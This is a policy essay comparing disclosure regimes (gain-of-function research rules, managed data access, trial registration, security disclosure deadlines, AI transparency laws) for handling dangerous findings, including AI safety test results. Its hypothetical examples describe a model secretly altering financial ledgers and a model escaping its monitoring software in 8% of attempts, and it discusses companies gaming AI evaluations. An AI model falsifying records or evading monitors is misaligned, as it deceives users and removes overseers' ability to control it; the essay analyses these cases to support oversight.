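The policy gives journals a small role. Editors "could consider" stricter review of papers on potentially dangerous work. Funders have more influence, because they can make a grant conditional on a plan for handling sensitive information. The harms that reviewers must consider can include an "information hazard", a term the policy doesn't define. A reviewer could therefore count the risk of publishing a result against the experiment itself.

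Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thought agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, argues that the policy prohibits experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. That seems the most natural reading, but under a footnote, reviewers are to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, so an agency could argue for funding similar experiments.

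Research that agencies had flagged since the 2025 order was still on hold. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explained that the hold would continue until the review body existed (due by 18 October) and the agencies had issued guidance (due by 17 November). Neither step appears to have been announced by mid-November, some 18 months after the order, which left the scientists involved with no end date for the hold.

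The rules also leave a gap for privately funded research. Institutions that receive federal funds for biology must report potentially dangerous work that others pay for, but a company that takes no federal money is only encouraged to follow similar rules. The law firm Jones Day (2026) noted on 17 November that stopping such research everywhere in the United States would still require a new law.

This is a serious problem for copying the system in AI, because private companies pay for most of the research on advanced models. Early review also does less good when a study reveals a danger that already exists. Fouchier's team created the virus it described, so refusing the grant would have prevented both the virus and the paper. In the bookkeeping case, the model would still alter ledgers if the company refused to pay for the 1,000 tasks. The refusal would prevent only the finding, which is what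 the former Meta researchers accused Meta's lawyers of doing.

### Who reviews the reviewers' friends?

NIH had paid for the bird flu research and housed the board that judged the papers. On 30 December 2011, days after the board's first recommendation became public, NIH's director and two of its other leaders defended the research in a *Washington Post* article called "A flu risk worth taking". In *The Fauci factor*, Wain-Hobson argues that no virologist could express an opinion either way after this, because the article came from the top of NIH. He writes for a group that campaigns against such experiments, and he offers little evidence that particular scientists kept quiet. NIH still had a conflict of interest, whether or not it changed anyone's vote. However, the board first voted for redaction, which a panel that simply protected NIH would be unlikely to do.

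The 2026 policy requires reviewers to be named and to have no conflicts of interest. It will be hard to find people who know enough to judge the work but have never done it, competed with those who do it or depended on the same funders. The review body must publish its recommendations each year but will leave out sensitive details, so outsiders may struggle to tell whether it treated similar projects alike.

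### Managed access to the 2025 *Science* paper

The 2026 policy mostly does not cover purely computational research, even when scientists use AI to design new germs, but it applies once they propose to make one. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead set up a group to monitor the use of AI in biology. Scientists who do computational studies therefore still have to decide for themselves what to publish.

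Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere faced this decision with a paper that appeared in *Science* in October 2025. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous genes. The team showed that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the screening missed them, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the researchers worked with four DNA companies to improve the screening software before publishing. Like the maker of the chatbot that gave away vouchers, the companies could fix much of the problem with an update.

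The paper explained the weakness and the repair, but the full data and code could have helped someone look for remaining gaps. Some of the people the authors consulted wanted everything public so that others could check and extend the work, while others urged restraint. The solution, described in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, was to give the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, which shares it according to how dangerous it is. The authors thus had an answer to each of the questions that had defeated the board in 2012:

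| Question | Bird flu papers, 2011–2012 | Protein design paper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the details? | No agency would take them | IBBIS |
| Who may apply? | People with a "legitimate need to know", never defined in practice | Researchers who state their identity, employer and purpose |
| Who decides? | Nobody agreed on this | A committee of biosecurity experts |
| What must recipients promise? | Nobody had drafted terms | To follow a usage agreement, including confidentiality |
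| What if the custodian closes? | There was no custodian | Another trusted organisation takes over |
| Can the details become public later? | Nobody had set a procedure | Yes, if the danger subsides |

IBBIS, the custodian, isn't entirely independent of the authors, because one of them, Tessa Alexanian, is a technical lead there. Her knowledge of the material is useful, but a scientist who suspects a mistake in the paper might prefer to apply to someone else. IBBIS could reassure such scientists by keeping her out of decisions on their applications.

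A committee will also make mistakes. Suppose 200 people apply and two of them want to misuse the material. If the committee recognises 90% of bad applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of honest ones, it will turn away about 12 people, of whom ten are honest. There is still a 19% chance that it will admit at least one of the two bad applicants (1 − 0.9²). That may be better than admitting everyone, but the honest applicants it refuses will need an explanation.

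Restricted access also makes a paper harder to check. Most readers of the *Science* paper have to trust its figures or apply to see the data. An independent team with access could repeat the main analysis and publish whether it got the same result, without releasing anything dangerous. Such a report would help readers more than approving many applicants who never report back.

### Proposals to restrict tools and data

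*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, January 2026) proposed extending the approach from one paper's data to AI tools for biology in general. Access would depend on how dangerous a tool is. For example, a tool that predicts the shape of an ordinary protein could remain open to all, while one that could help design a virus might be available only to vetted users.

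*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares this with a proposal published in *Science* to control the data that such tools learn from. Leaving data out of a model offers only limited protection if the data is public, because other people can add it later. Restricting the data itself may therefore be necessary. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model of genetic sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Black and colleagues then trained it on some of these viruses and found that it became better at predicting others.

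The *Science* proposal would restrict only the most worrying data on pathogens, to spare ordinary research. It can do little about data that thousands of laboratories have already copied, so it would mainly affect new results. The graders would also have trouble defining which data is dangerous, since a sequence that looks harmless today may become dangerous when a better model can learn something from it. They would need a way to move data between levels, but moving it to a stricter level is less effective once anyone has downloaded it.

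Some countries would bear more of the burden than others. In 2012, the board recognised that the bird flu findings could help most in countries where the virus was already common, and worried that redaction would damage cooperation with those countries. A screening committee will find it easier to verify a professor at a famous university than a government veterinarian with no publications in a country where the virus is killing chickens, though the veterinarian may need the data sooner. The custodian could let national health authorities vouch for such applicants. It could also publish how many applicants it accepts and refuses from each country. If it refused 30% of applications from poor countries and 5% from rich ones, it would at least have to explain the difference.

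## Rules that take the veto away: trial registration and disclosure deadlines

Medicine and software security both have rules that set a date for publishing certain findings. If everyone follows these rules, a company cannot hold those findings back indefinitely by refusing consent. Drug companies can still keep their manufacturing methods secret, and software makers still get time to fix a flaw before it is made public.

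### Drug companies' power over trial papers

A company that pays for a drug trial usually has a large say in the protocol, the document that sets out how doctors will run the trial. Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) read the protocols of 44 industry trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* reports that 40 of them restricted the researchers' right to publish, and that none of the resulting papers mentioned the restrictions.

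Ten years later, little had changed. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* reports restrictions in 41 of 44 Danish trials approved in 2004, and similar restrictions in a more recent sample. In the recent trials, no researchers told patients about the restrictions.

In a larger set of protocols from Switzerland, Germany and Canada, 393 of 456 (86%) let the sponsor disapprove a paper or at least review it. That figure includes both sponsors who could block a paper and those who could only comment, so fewer than 86% may have had a veto. About a quarter of the journal articles in this set mentioned the agreement.

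Universities could have refused such terms. In a 2004 survey of 107 American medical schools, about 85% said they wouldn't sign a contract that let the sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. But a sponsor that wanted a veto could take its trial to one of the other 16 or so.

### How registration works

Registration leaves these contracts in place but makes them matter less. In the United States it works like this:

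1. Before the first patient enrols, the sponsor enters the trial in a public registry, usually ClinicalTrials.gov, and states what the trial will measure.
2. Journals check that it did. Since 2005, the members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors have refused trials that nobody registered before enrolment, as *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* explains.
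3. The sponsor must send its results to the registry, generally within a year of the date when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. According to Gottfried (2026), in *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors*, it fills in tables showing who took part, what happened on each outcome and what side effects occurred.
4. If the results don't arrive, the FDA can send a formal notice, and then seek fines or even prosecution.

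The sponsor can still choose not to write a journal article, or write a flattering one, but it can't lawfully keep the results out of the registry. Readers can also compare the article with the registry entry, which would have exposed the switched outcomes in the antidepressant trials.

*Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared registry results with journal articles for large late-stage trials published in leading journals in 2016 and early 2017. In 74% of the trials, at least one result in the article differed from the registry. One small mismatch was enough to count a trial, so the figure doesn't measure how often researchers deceived readers. Nobody could have looked for these mismatches without the registry.

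The law also has large gaps. It exempts the earliest trials in people, studies that only observe patients, and tests of behavioural treatments. By July 2024 the registry held more than 500,000 studies, most of them exempt, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. In October 2020, thirty British universities had 1,468 trials on the registry that were overdue by international standards. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted only four that broke American law. The true number was probably higher, because a court ruling that year extended the law to older trials.

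### Do sponsors obey?

DeVito and colleagues (2020) found that sponsors had reported about 41% of due trials on time. The newest official figure comes from the FDA, which announced in April 2026 that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. The FDA's figure doesn't distinguish trials reported three years late from those reported on time, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether punctual reporting has improved.

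On 30 March, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said companies were far too often "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results", according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. Some surely were, but *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that 19% of 1,091 trials with ties to seven universities had produced no results in any form after five years. University researchers have less commercial reason to hide a result, so some of the missing results are probably due to neglect.

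The FDA can seek fines of more than $10,000 a day but has rarely even sent the formal noncompliance letter that comes first. *Drugmakers Failing to Make Clinical Trial Results Public, FDA Says*, from the campaigning newsletter tdefender, cites a trade publication's count of only eight such letters since 2021. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*, reported that two more went to the companies Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026. That makes about one letter for every 300 trials on the FDA's list. The FDA doesn't publicly track who complies, so the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute does, in *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which names the sponsor of each overdue trial.

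A law requiring disclosure seems to increase reporting even when officials hardly enforce it. The California study found that 46% of its trials had results in the registry, and compared this with an earlier figure of 77% for trials under a federal mandate. The comparison is rough, since sponsors of the trials under the mandate may have more staff for paperwork.

*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* offers a closer look at psychiatric and neurological drugs, before and after the law applied:

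| Trials behind approved drugs | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 65 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
| Results in the registry | 10 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
| Trials without a positive result that nobody published | 10 of 29 | 0 of 6 |
| Trials without a positive result, published with a misleading interpretation | 7 of 29 | 1 of 6 |

The change in registry results is too large to be chance. The change in unpublished trials is less certain because it rests on only six trials. If sponsors had kept hiding about a third of such trials, there would still have been an 8% chance that none of the six was hidden (0.66⁶). These companies also wanted the FDA to approve their drugs, which gave them more reason to obey the rules than a professor whose drug never went on sale.

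### The 90-day deadline

In software security, the finding usually belongs to someone outside the vendor. Under coordinated disclosure, that person reports the flaw to the vendor privately and publishes later, and the main argument is over who sets the date. Researchers at Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had let vendors choose for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed, according to Project Zero (2019), so the team set its own deadline of 90 days.

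By July 2025, vendors had repaired 95.5% of 2,131 flaws before the deadline (some with a short extension), and Project Zero had published 95 without a repair. One vendor responded 40% faster than before. These are Google's own figures and have no comparison group, but vendors plainly had a new reason to hurry. They also gained nothing by denying a flaw, because if a vendor said it wouldn't repair one, Project Zero published the report with an assessment of the vendor's answer.

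On 13 November 2026 the team made the rule stricter. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team would publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, repaired or not. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Under the old rule, vendors that met the deadline got another 30 days for users to install the repair. The new rule ends that extension. A vendor can ask the team to publish earlier, but normally not later. The team has made rare exceptions for hardware and says it will continue to. For example, it published the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown 216 days after reporting them.

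The hurry is due to AI, which helps attackers find the same flaws. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let people shop online for free, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. If an attacker has a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw each day, the chance of finding it during 90 days of secrecy is 9%. At 1% a day, the chance is 60%, and cutting the period to 30 days would reduce it to 26%.

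AI also weakens Project Zero's old argument that publishing an unpatched flaw did little harm because turning the report into an attack took so much skill and work. Anand used a language model to build an attack from a published patch in half an hour, and a detailed report should be at least as useful to an attacker. Vendors also objected that suddenly shortening the disclosure period would expose flaws they weren't yet equipped to fix. Silvanovich accepted this as a reason to shorten it in stages.

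A disclosure deadline can make a slow company fix flaws sooner, but some overworked volunteers can't keep up with even the present deadline. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of repairs for 629, or 12%, though some of the reports were probably recent. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up".

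Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced each report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. The announcement names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025) called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six flaws that were still unrepaired after their deadlines. Five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and the oldest report was more than seven months old. Google therefore lets an in-house team tell the public when Google misses a deadline, which is very close to what an AI company would have to allow, although Google could withdraw that permission.

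### Volkswagen and the car-key paper

A researcher can keep to a disclosure deadline only if no court stops her. Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Baris Ege found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a system that lets a car recognise its own key. They told the chip's manufacturer in November 2012, according to a passage of their paper quoted by the Dutch law firm SOLV. They told Volkswagen, which used the chip, in May 2013, according to Bitdefender's *Silenced for two years by Volkswagen, car hackers reveal their paper*. A major security conference had accepted the paper for August 2013, nine months after the first warning.

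Volkswagen sued, arguing that the paper would help thieves, and on 25 June the High Court in London issued a temporary injunction. Garcia's employer, the University of Birmingham, had defended publication on grounds of academic freedom and the public interest, and said it was disappointed but would respect the decision (Satter, 2013, *Volkswagen stops academics from revealing car hack*). The researchers withdrew the paper and gave a talk that left out its technical core. They also posted a notice with a cryptographic hash of the original (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*).

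The paper finally appeared in August 2015. The researchers had agreed with Volkswagen to remove one sentence, which described part of the chip's calculations, according to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw* (2015).

Volkswagen's worry was reasonable, because drivers can't replace the chip in a car key with a download. But the researchers said they had used a program that had been online since 2009, so determined thieves could have made the same discovery. The lawsuit also led to headlines saying that thieves could defeat the locks of millions of cars, while other experts had to wait two years to check the claim. If both sides had agreed to the one-sentence cut in 2013, the paper could have come out on time with the same protection.

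### The ledger finding under both rules

Suppose the company with the altered ledgers had adopted both systems before its four researchers began. The clock starts when they give their results to the engineers, six weeks before the launch:

| Day | What happens | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | The researchers register the 1,000 tasks, the model version and what they will count | Have the registry keep the entry sealed until launch |
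| 0 | The engineers learn that the model altered 60 ledgers | Begin repairs and point out mistakes in the paper |
| 7 | A public log announces a finding about financial tasks, due on day 90 | Keep all details private |
| 42 | The company launches the model | Postpone the launch or warn customers |
| 90 | The researchers publish | Remove the trigger prompts and log the reason |

The manager, the lawyer and the communications staff can all comment, but none can change the disclosure date. Customers learn the 6% rate, but the prompts are redacted to keep them from a dishonest bookkeeper. The log entry for the redaction would give a reason and a review date, as in Navaie's proposal.

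A 90-day deadline copied from security can be too long for an unreleased model, because security deadlines are meant for products people already use. In the example, customers would rely on the model for almost seven weeks before they heard about the ledgers. The deadline for an unreleased model should be its launch date if that comes before the 90 days end.

It is less clear who would enforce the deadline. Project Zero reports mostly on other companies' software, so a vendor can complain but can't order the team to stop. The four researchers, however, work for the company whose product they are criticising. An outsider could hold a sealed copy of the paper and publish it on day 90, but only if the company agreed before it knew the result.

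### Tests that cost almost nothing

Several recent proposals would bring registration to AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they had registered this interpretation, publicly or with a credible third party. In the ledger case, the company might register in advance that more than five altered accounts in 1,000 would make the model unfit for bookkeeping. It couldn't then raise the limit to 100 after finding 60.

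*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites a forthcoming protocol, PREP-eval, for registering and reporting AI evaluations. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that AI conferences and journals could start requiring registration, but acknowledges that publishers and reviewers would have to agree. Even then, conferences and journals would have less power than medical editors, because an AI company can do without them unless the law requires registration.

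Registration also works in medicine partly because trials are expensive. The antidepressant trials in the FDA's files averaged about 170 patients each, so a company couldn't easily run 20 and register the best. An AI company can run 20 versions of a test in an afternoon. If a model alters 6% of ledgers, a test with 50 tasks has about a 5% chance of finding no alterations. If the company runs 20 such tests, there is about a 60% chance that at least one finds none. The company could then register that test, run the same tasks again and report a clean result from a registered evaluation.

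Researchers can try different models and settings until one gives the answer they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the test before the next model is released. Its team ran 11 configurations on 14 existing models, registered the whole protocol on 25 March 2026, and then ran it on six models released afterwards. The first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, was the official test, and the team labelled the other five exploratory. This method prevents outside researchers without early access from trying out settings on the model beforehand. It protects much less against a company's wishful thinking, because the developer's own staff have early versions for months.

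Researchers could also disclose how many attempts they made. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tested and whether they fixed the model and prompts in advance. A company's computers could record every run automatically, which would make the answers easier to check. But thousands of runs are for debugging or idle curiosity, and a complete list would make the few that matter hard to find.

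Researchers also find many faults by accident. The four researchers may have planned to measure bookkeeping errors and noticed the altered entries only when they read the transcripts. The same paper recommends that journals treat unregistered results as exploratory or preliminary. That is sound statistical advice, but a company could use the label to play down an alarming discovery. The researchers could protect themselves by registering a second test with 1,000 new tasks. For the original discovery, a disclosure deadline works better than a registry because it covers findings whether or not anyone was looking for them.

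### Faults that outlast the deadline

Vendors repair most software flaws by changing some code, but an engineer who wants a model to stop altering ledgers may have to retrain it, and even then the behaviour may only become rarer. If the rate fell from 6% to 0.5%, a firm that reconciled 400 accounts a year would still expect two false reconciliations. Project Zero often had to negotiate with vendors over whether a flaw counted as repaired, and under its new policy the disclosure date no longer depends on the answer. Such a policy would suit AI models even better, since their flaws may be only partly repaired.

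Companies have so far been more willing to set such deadlines for other people's software than for their own. Under *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic aims, from January 2027, to publish serious flaws that its models find in others' code after 30 days and lesser ones after 45, or sooner if a fix is ready. Reports that outsiders send to Anthropic fall under a separate policy. In *Expanding Transparency*, Google promises to automatically publish reports about its own products that earned the finder at least $10,000, but no sooner than 30 days after the fix. Under a rule like that, an AI company could keep a flaw private for as long as the flaw remained unfixed.

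Whether to publish an unrepaired fault should depend on who can act on the news. Customers can act on the ledger finding, so the company should publish it on time even if its engineers have made no progress on a fix. But if the finding is a method for getting weapons advice out of a model that anyone can download, attackers are best placed to use it, and the developer can't recall the copies. The company could then announce on the due date that the fault exists, give the method only to vetted researchers, and let someone outside the company decide on any extension. Project Zero had extended its deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases when it last published a count. An AI company that needed extensions for half of its findings would have to explain why its faults were so much more dangerous than other companies' faults.

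## Transparency laws: what must be published and what may be removed

A company can drop a deadline it set for itself whenever it wants, so lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have made some disclosures compulsory. Their rules also let developers remove material before publishing it, so what the public can read depends on both which documents are required and what may be removed from them.

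### Three state laws and a European one

The three state laws share most of their wording. They cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they place most duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, as defined in the law's whistleblower section.

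Every developer above the computing threshold must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report has to give basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can put all of this in its system card.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter at first. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to two state authorities and to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But Hochul had signed on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended version she signed on 27 March 2026 has neither requirement. It closely follows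 California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), still goes further than California's law in a few ways. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office might use this power to ask for the unredacted documents, though a developer could argue that lawmakers deliberately dropped that duty.

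Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York had enacted such a requirement earlier but repealed it before it took effect. The Illinois bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

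The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the European Commission's AI Office and to publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. Developers following its safety chapter send the AI Office a full report on each model, but publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025, but it is still bound by the Act and can show compliance in another way.

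| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| What the public gets | Framework, and a report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; safety summaries where necessary |
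| What the authorities get | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | The same | The same, plus the redacted audit report | Documentation on request; the full model report under the Code |
| Model report due | By release | By release | By release | By release, as a rule |
| Incident report due | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
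| Who decides on redactions | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, for the public summary |
| Must it justify them? | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | No express duty |
| Who has a right to the full text | Nobody, expressly | Nobody, expressly | The auditor | The AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

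In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The maximum fines are much higher in Europe than in California. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in Europe, or 3% of its turnover. In California, a company just above the $500 million revenue line for large developers would pay at most 0.2% of its annual revenue per violation, and a bigger company would pay a smaller share. Developers below that line must still publish basic facts about their models, but none of the three state laws sets a fine for failing to do so.

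### A test result removed as a trade secret

The altered ledgers would probably not appear in any of the state reports, since they don't amount to a catastrophic risk. Suppose instead that the company tests whether its new model can escape its monitoring software, and the model succeeds in 40 of 500 attempts. SB 53 covers the danger of a model evading its developer's control. The company includes the test in its system card but blacks out the result as a trade secret.

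SB 53 allows redactions only where they are "necessary" to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. An account of how the model escaped might well reveal the design of the monitoring software. The company therefore has a good case for removing that account, but a weak case for removing the 8% success rate, which reveals very little about the software.

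The company must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version. It might write, "We removed one result of a monitoring test because it would reveal how our software works." The description can be vaguer if this much detail would reveal the secret. The company must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the fine. SB 53 gives the Attorney General no express right to see the missing figure, so the office would have to use its general investigative powers or obtain the figure during a lawsuit. Customers and outside researchers can only complain to the Attorney General. An employee who works on such risks can report a suspected violation, and is probably the only person who could know that the company removed something it should have published.

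SB 53 requires a company to justify any redactions and keep the redacted information for five years, but a company can arguably avoid both duties by publishing a vague summary with nothing blacked out. The law requires only summaries of assessments and results, so the company could write that its model "showed some ability to evade monitoring under test conditions". If it wrote that the model showed no such ability, it would risk breaking the ban on materially false or misleading statements, although the ban excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

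The report also only needs to cover assessments the company carried out under its own framework. If two researchers had run the monitoring test on their own initiative, the company could argue that the report didn't have to mention it.

### What an auditor can see

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may forbid note-taking. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

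The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the law that contains the redaction rule, so she could report that the developer didn't need to remove the 8%. Neither of the other two states provides for an outsider to check this.

The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, but may redact it on the same grounds as its own documents. In principle, the developer could remove part of the auditor's criticism of its redactions. State officials also receive the redacted version. Yet the law exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the state from public records requests, so its drafters seem to have thought that officials might obtain one.

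She also checks only whether the company followed its own framework, not whether its models are safe. If the framework allowed the release of a model that evades monitoring in 8% of attempts, and the company followed the framework, she would have to report that it had complied.

California has taken a voluntary approach to outside verification. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In a press release from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" for independent verification organisations. The state has until the start of 2028 to certify these organisations, according to the office's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Newsom also signed AB 1405 on 9 September, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for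 their independence, CIO Dive reported.

It isn't yet clear how demanding the verifiers will be. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, analysing the bill before its final amendments, described them as "super-auditors" who could judge whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum, whereas CIO Dive says they will assess compliance with state law. A company that expects a bad verdict needn't ask for one, and the law will put pressure on it only if most of its competitors get verified and customers start to wonder why it hasn't.

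### The federal bill and the White House accord

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require model cards, risk frameworks, incident reports and independent audits nationwide, with duties that depend on the size of the developer. Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

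The bill's auditors would have a harder job than those in Illinois. They would have to decide whether a company's safety protocols were rigorous enough to deal with catastrophic risk, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. An auditor could therefore object to the 8% evasion rate even if the company's own framework allowed it. OpenAI supports this part but hasn't endorsed the whole bill.

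Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and sponsored SB 813, says the government would license competing verifiers and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. That would help with the problem of companies choosing and paying their own auditors, since a verifier that approved everything might lose its licence. But officials would usually discover unreliable work only after something had gone wrong. Fathom itself wants the bill to give the government more ways to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

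The bill's sponsors want uniform national standards instead of rules that vary by state. If the final text overrode the state laws, its redaction rules would matter more than anything in California's or Illinois's laws. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Like the federal whistleblower bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse if it doesn't pass by early January.

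Until then, the national arrangement is a voluntary accord that President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. No court can enforce it, so a company that disliked its auditor's findings could withdraw and suffer only bad publicity.

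### Models that a company uses but never releases

The state laws require a developer to publish a report when it makes a model available to others, but not when it only uses the model itself or lets evaluators test it. Yet a company may give its most capable model to its own researchers months before the public hears of it, and use it to write the code and training data for the next model.

Under SB 53, reporting on such models is mostly private. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. In New York and Illinois, a developer needs state officials' agreement to use a different schedule. All three states exempt the summaries from public records requests. The developer's public framework must also describe how it manages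 these risks, but that description doesn't include the results of its assessments.

None of this specifies what the summaries should contain. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, drew up a list for models that companies use for work such as AI research, evaluations and the production of training data. They included models that are also on sale, because a public model can do sensitive work inside the company too. Their questions include:

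- How well does the model do on tests of AI research and engineering, and how much of the company's internal computing does it use?
- Does it usually work without human guidance for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- What share of the changes to the training of new models does a human expert review?
- Has the company tried to get the model to fool its monitors?
- Which uses has the company forbidden, and roughly how many employees have access?

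The question about human review seems especially useful. Suppose a model makes 1,000 changes to its successor's training in a month and 1% of them are harmful. If experts review 90% of the changes and catch every harmful one they see, one harmful change gets through on average. If they review only 20%, eight get through. A company could publish the review rate without revealing the changes to competitors.

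Some disclosures would be riskier than others. A rival that saw a sudden rise in a company's internal computing could learn of a new model long before its release, and might hurry its own. Details of the safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish general summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders, or publish some facts after a short delay. They propose new test scores after every major update to an internal model, and at least every 90 days.

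They acknowledge that regulators may still dislike what they read, and that a company that admits its model works unsupervised for days may attract unwelcome attention, but they argue that a company is better off finding such problems early. That is true of a company that means to fix them, but one that relies on unsupervised work to stay ahead of its rivals may prefer not to be asked about it.

### Telling a regulator and telling the public

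A company has less reason to leave trade secrets and dangerous details out of a report to a regulator, which can read them without passing them to a competitor or a criminal. The regulator can also compare companies' reports and, if the law allows, demand more information. If a report is published, a customer can stop using the model, a researcher can repeat the test, and a journalist can ask why a rival's model did much better. Publication also protects against a regulator that is short of staff or too friendly with the industry.

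Many people reading a summary can be more likely to catch a mistake than a few people reading the full report. Suppose a company's report contains a serious mistake, and each of three officials who read the full version has a 5% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one does is about 14%. If 100 outsiders read a summary with so little detail that each has only a 0.5% chance, the chance that at least one notices is about 39%. These figures assume that readers notice mistakes independently, and that the summary retains some trace of the mistake. This is a good reason to give officials the full text and everyone else a summary, as the EU's Code does when a public summary is necessary.

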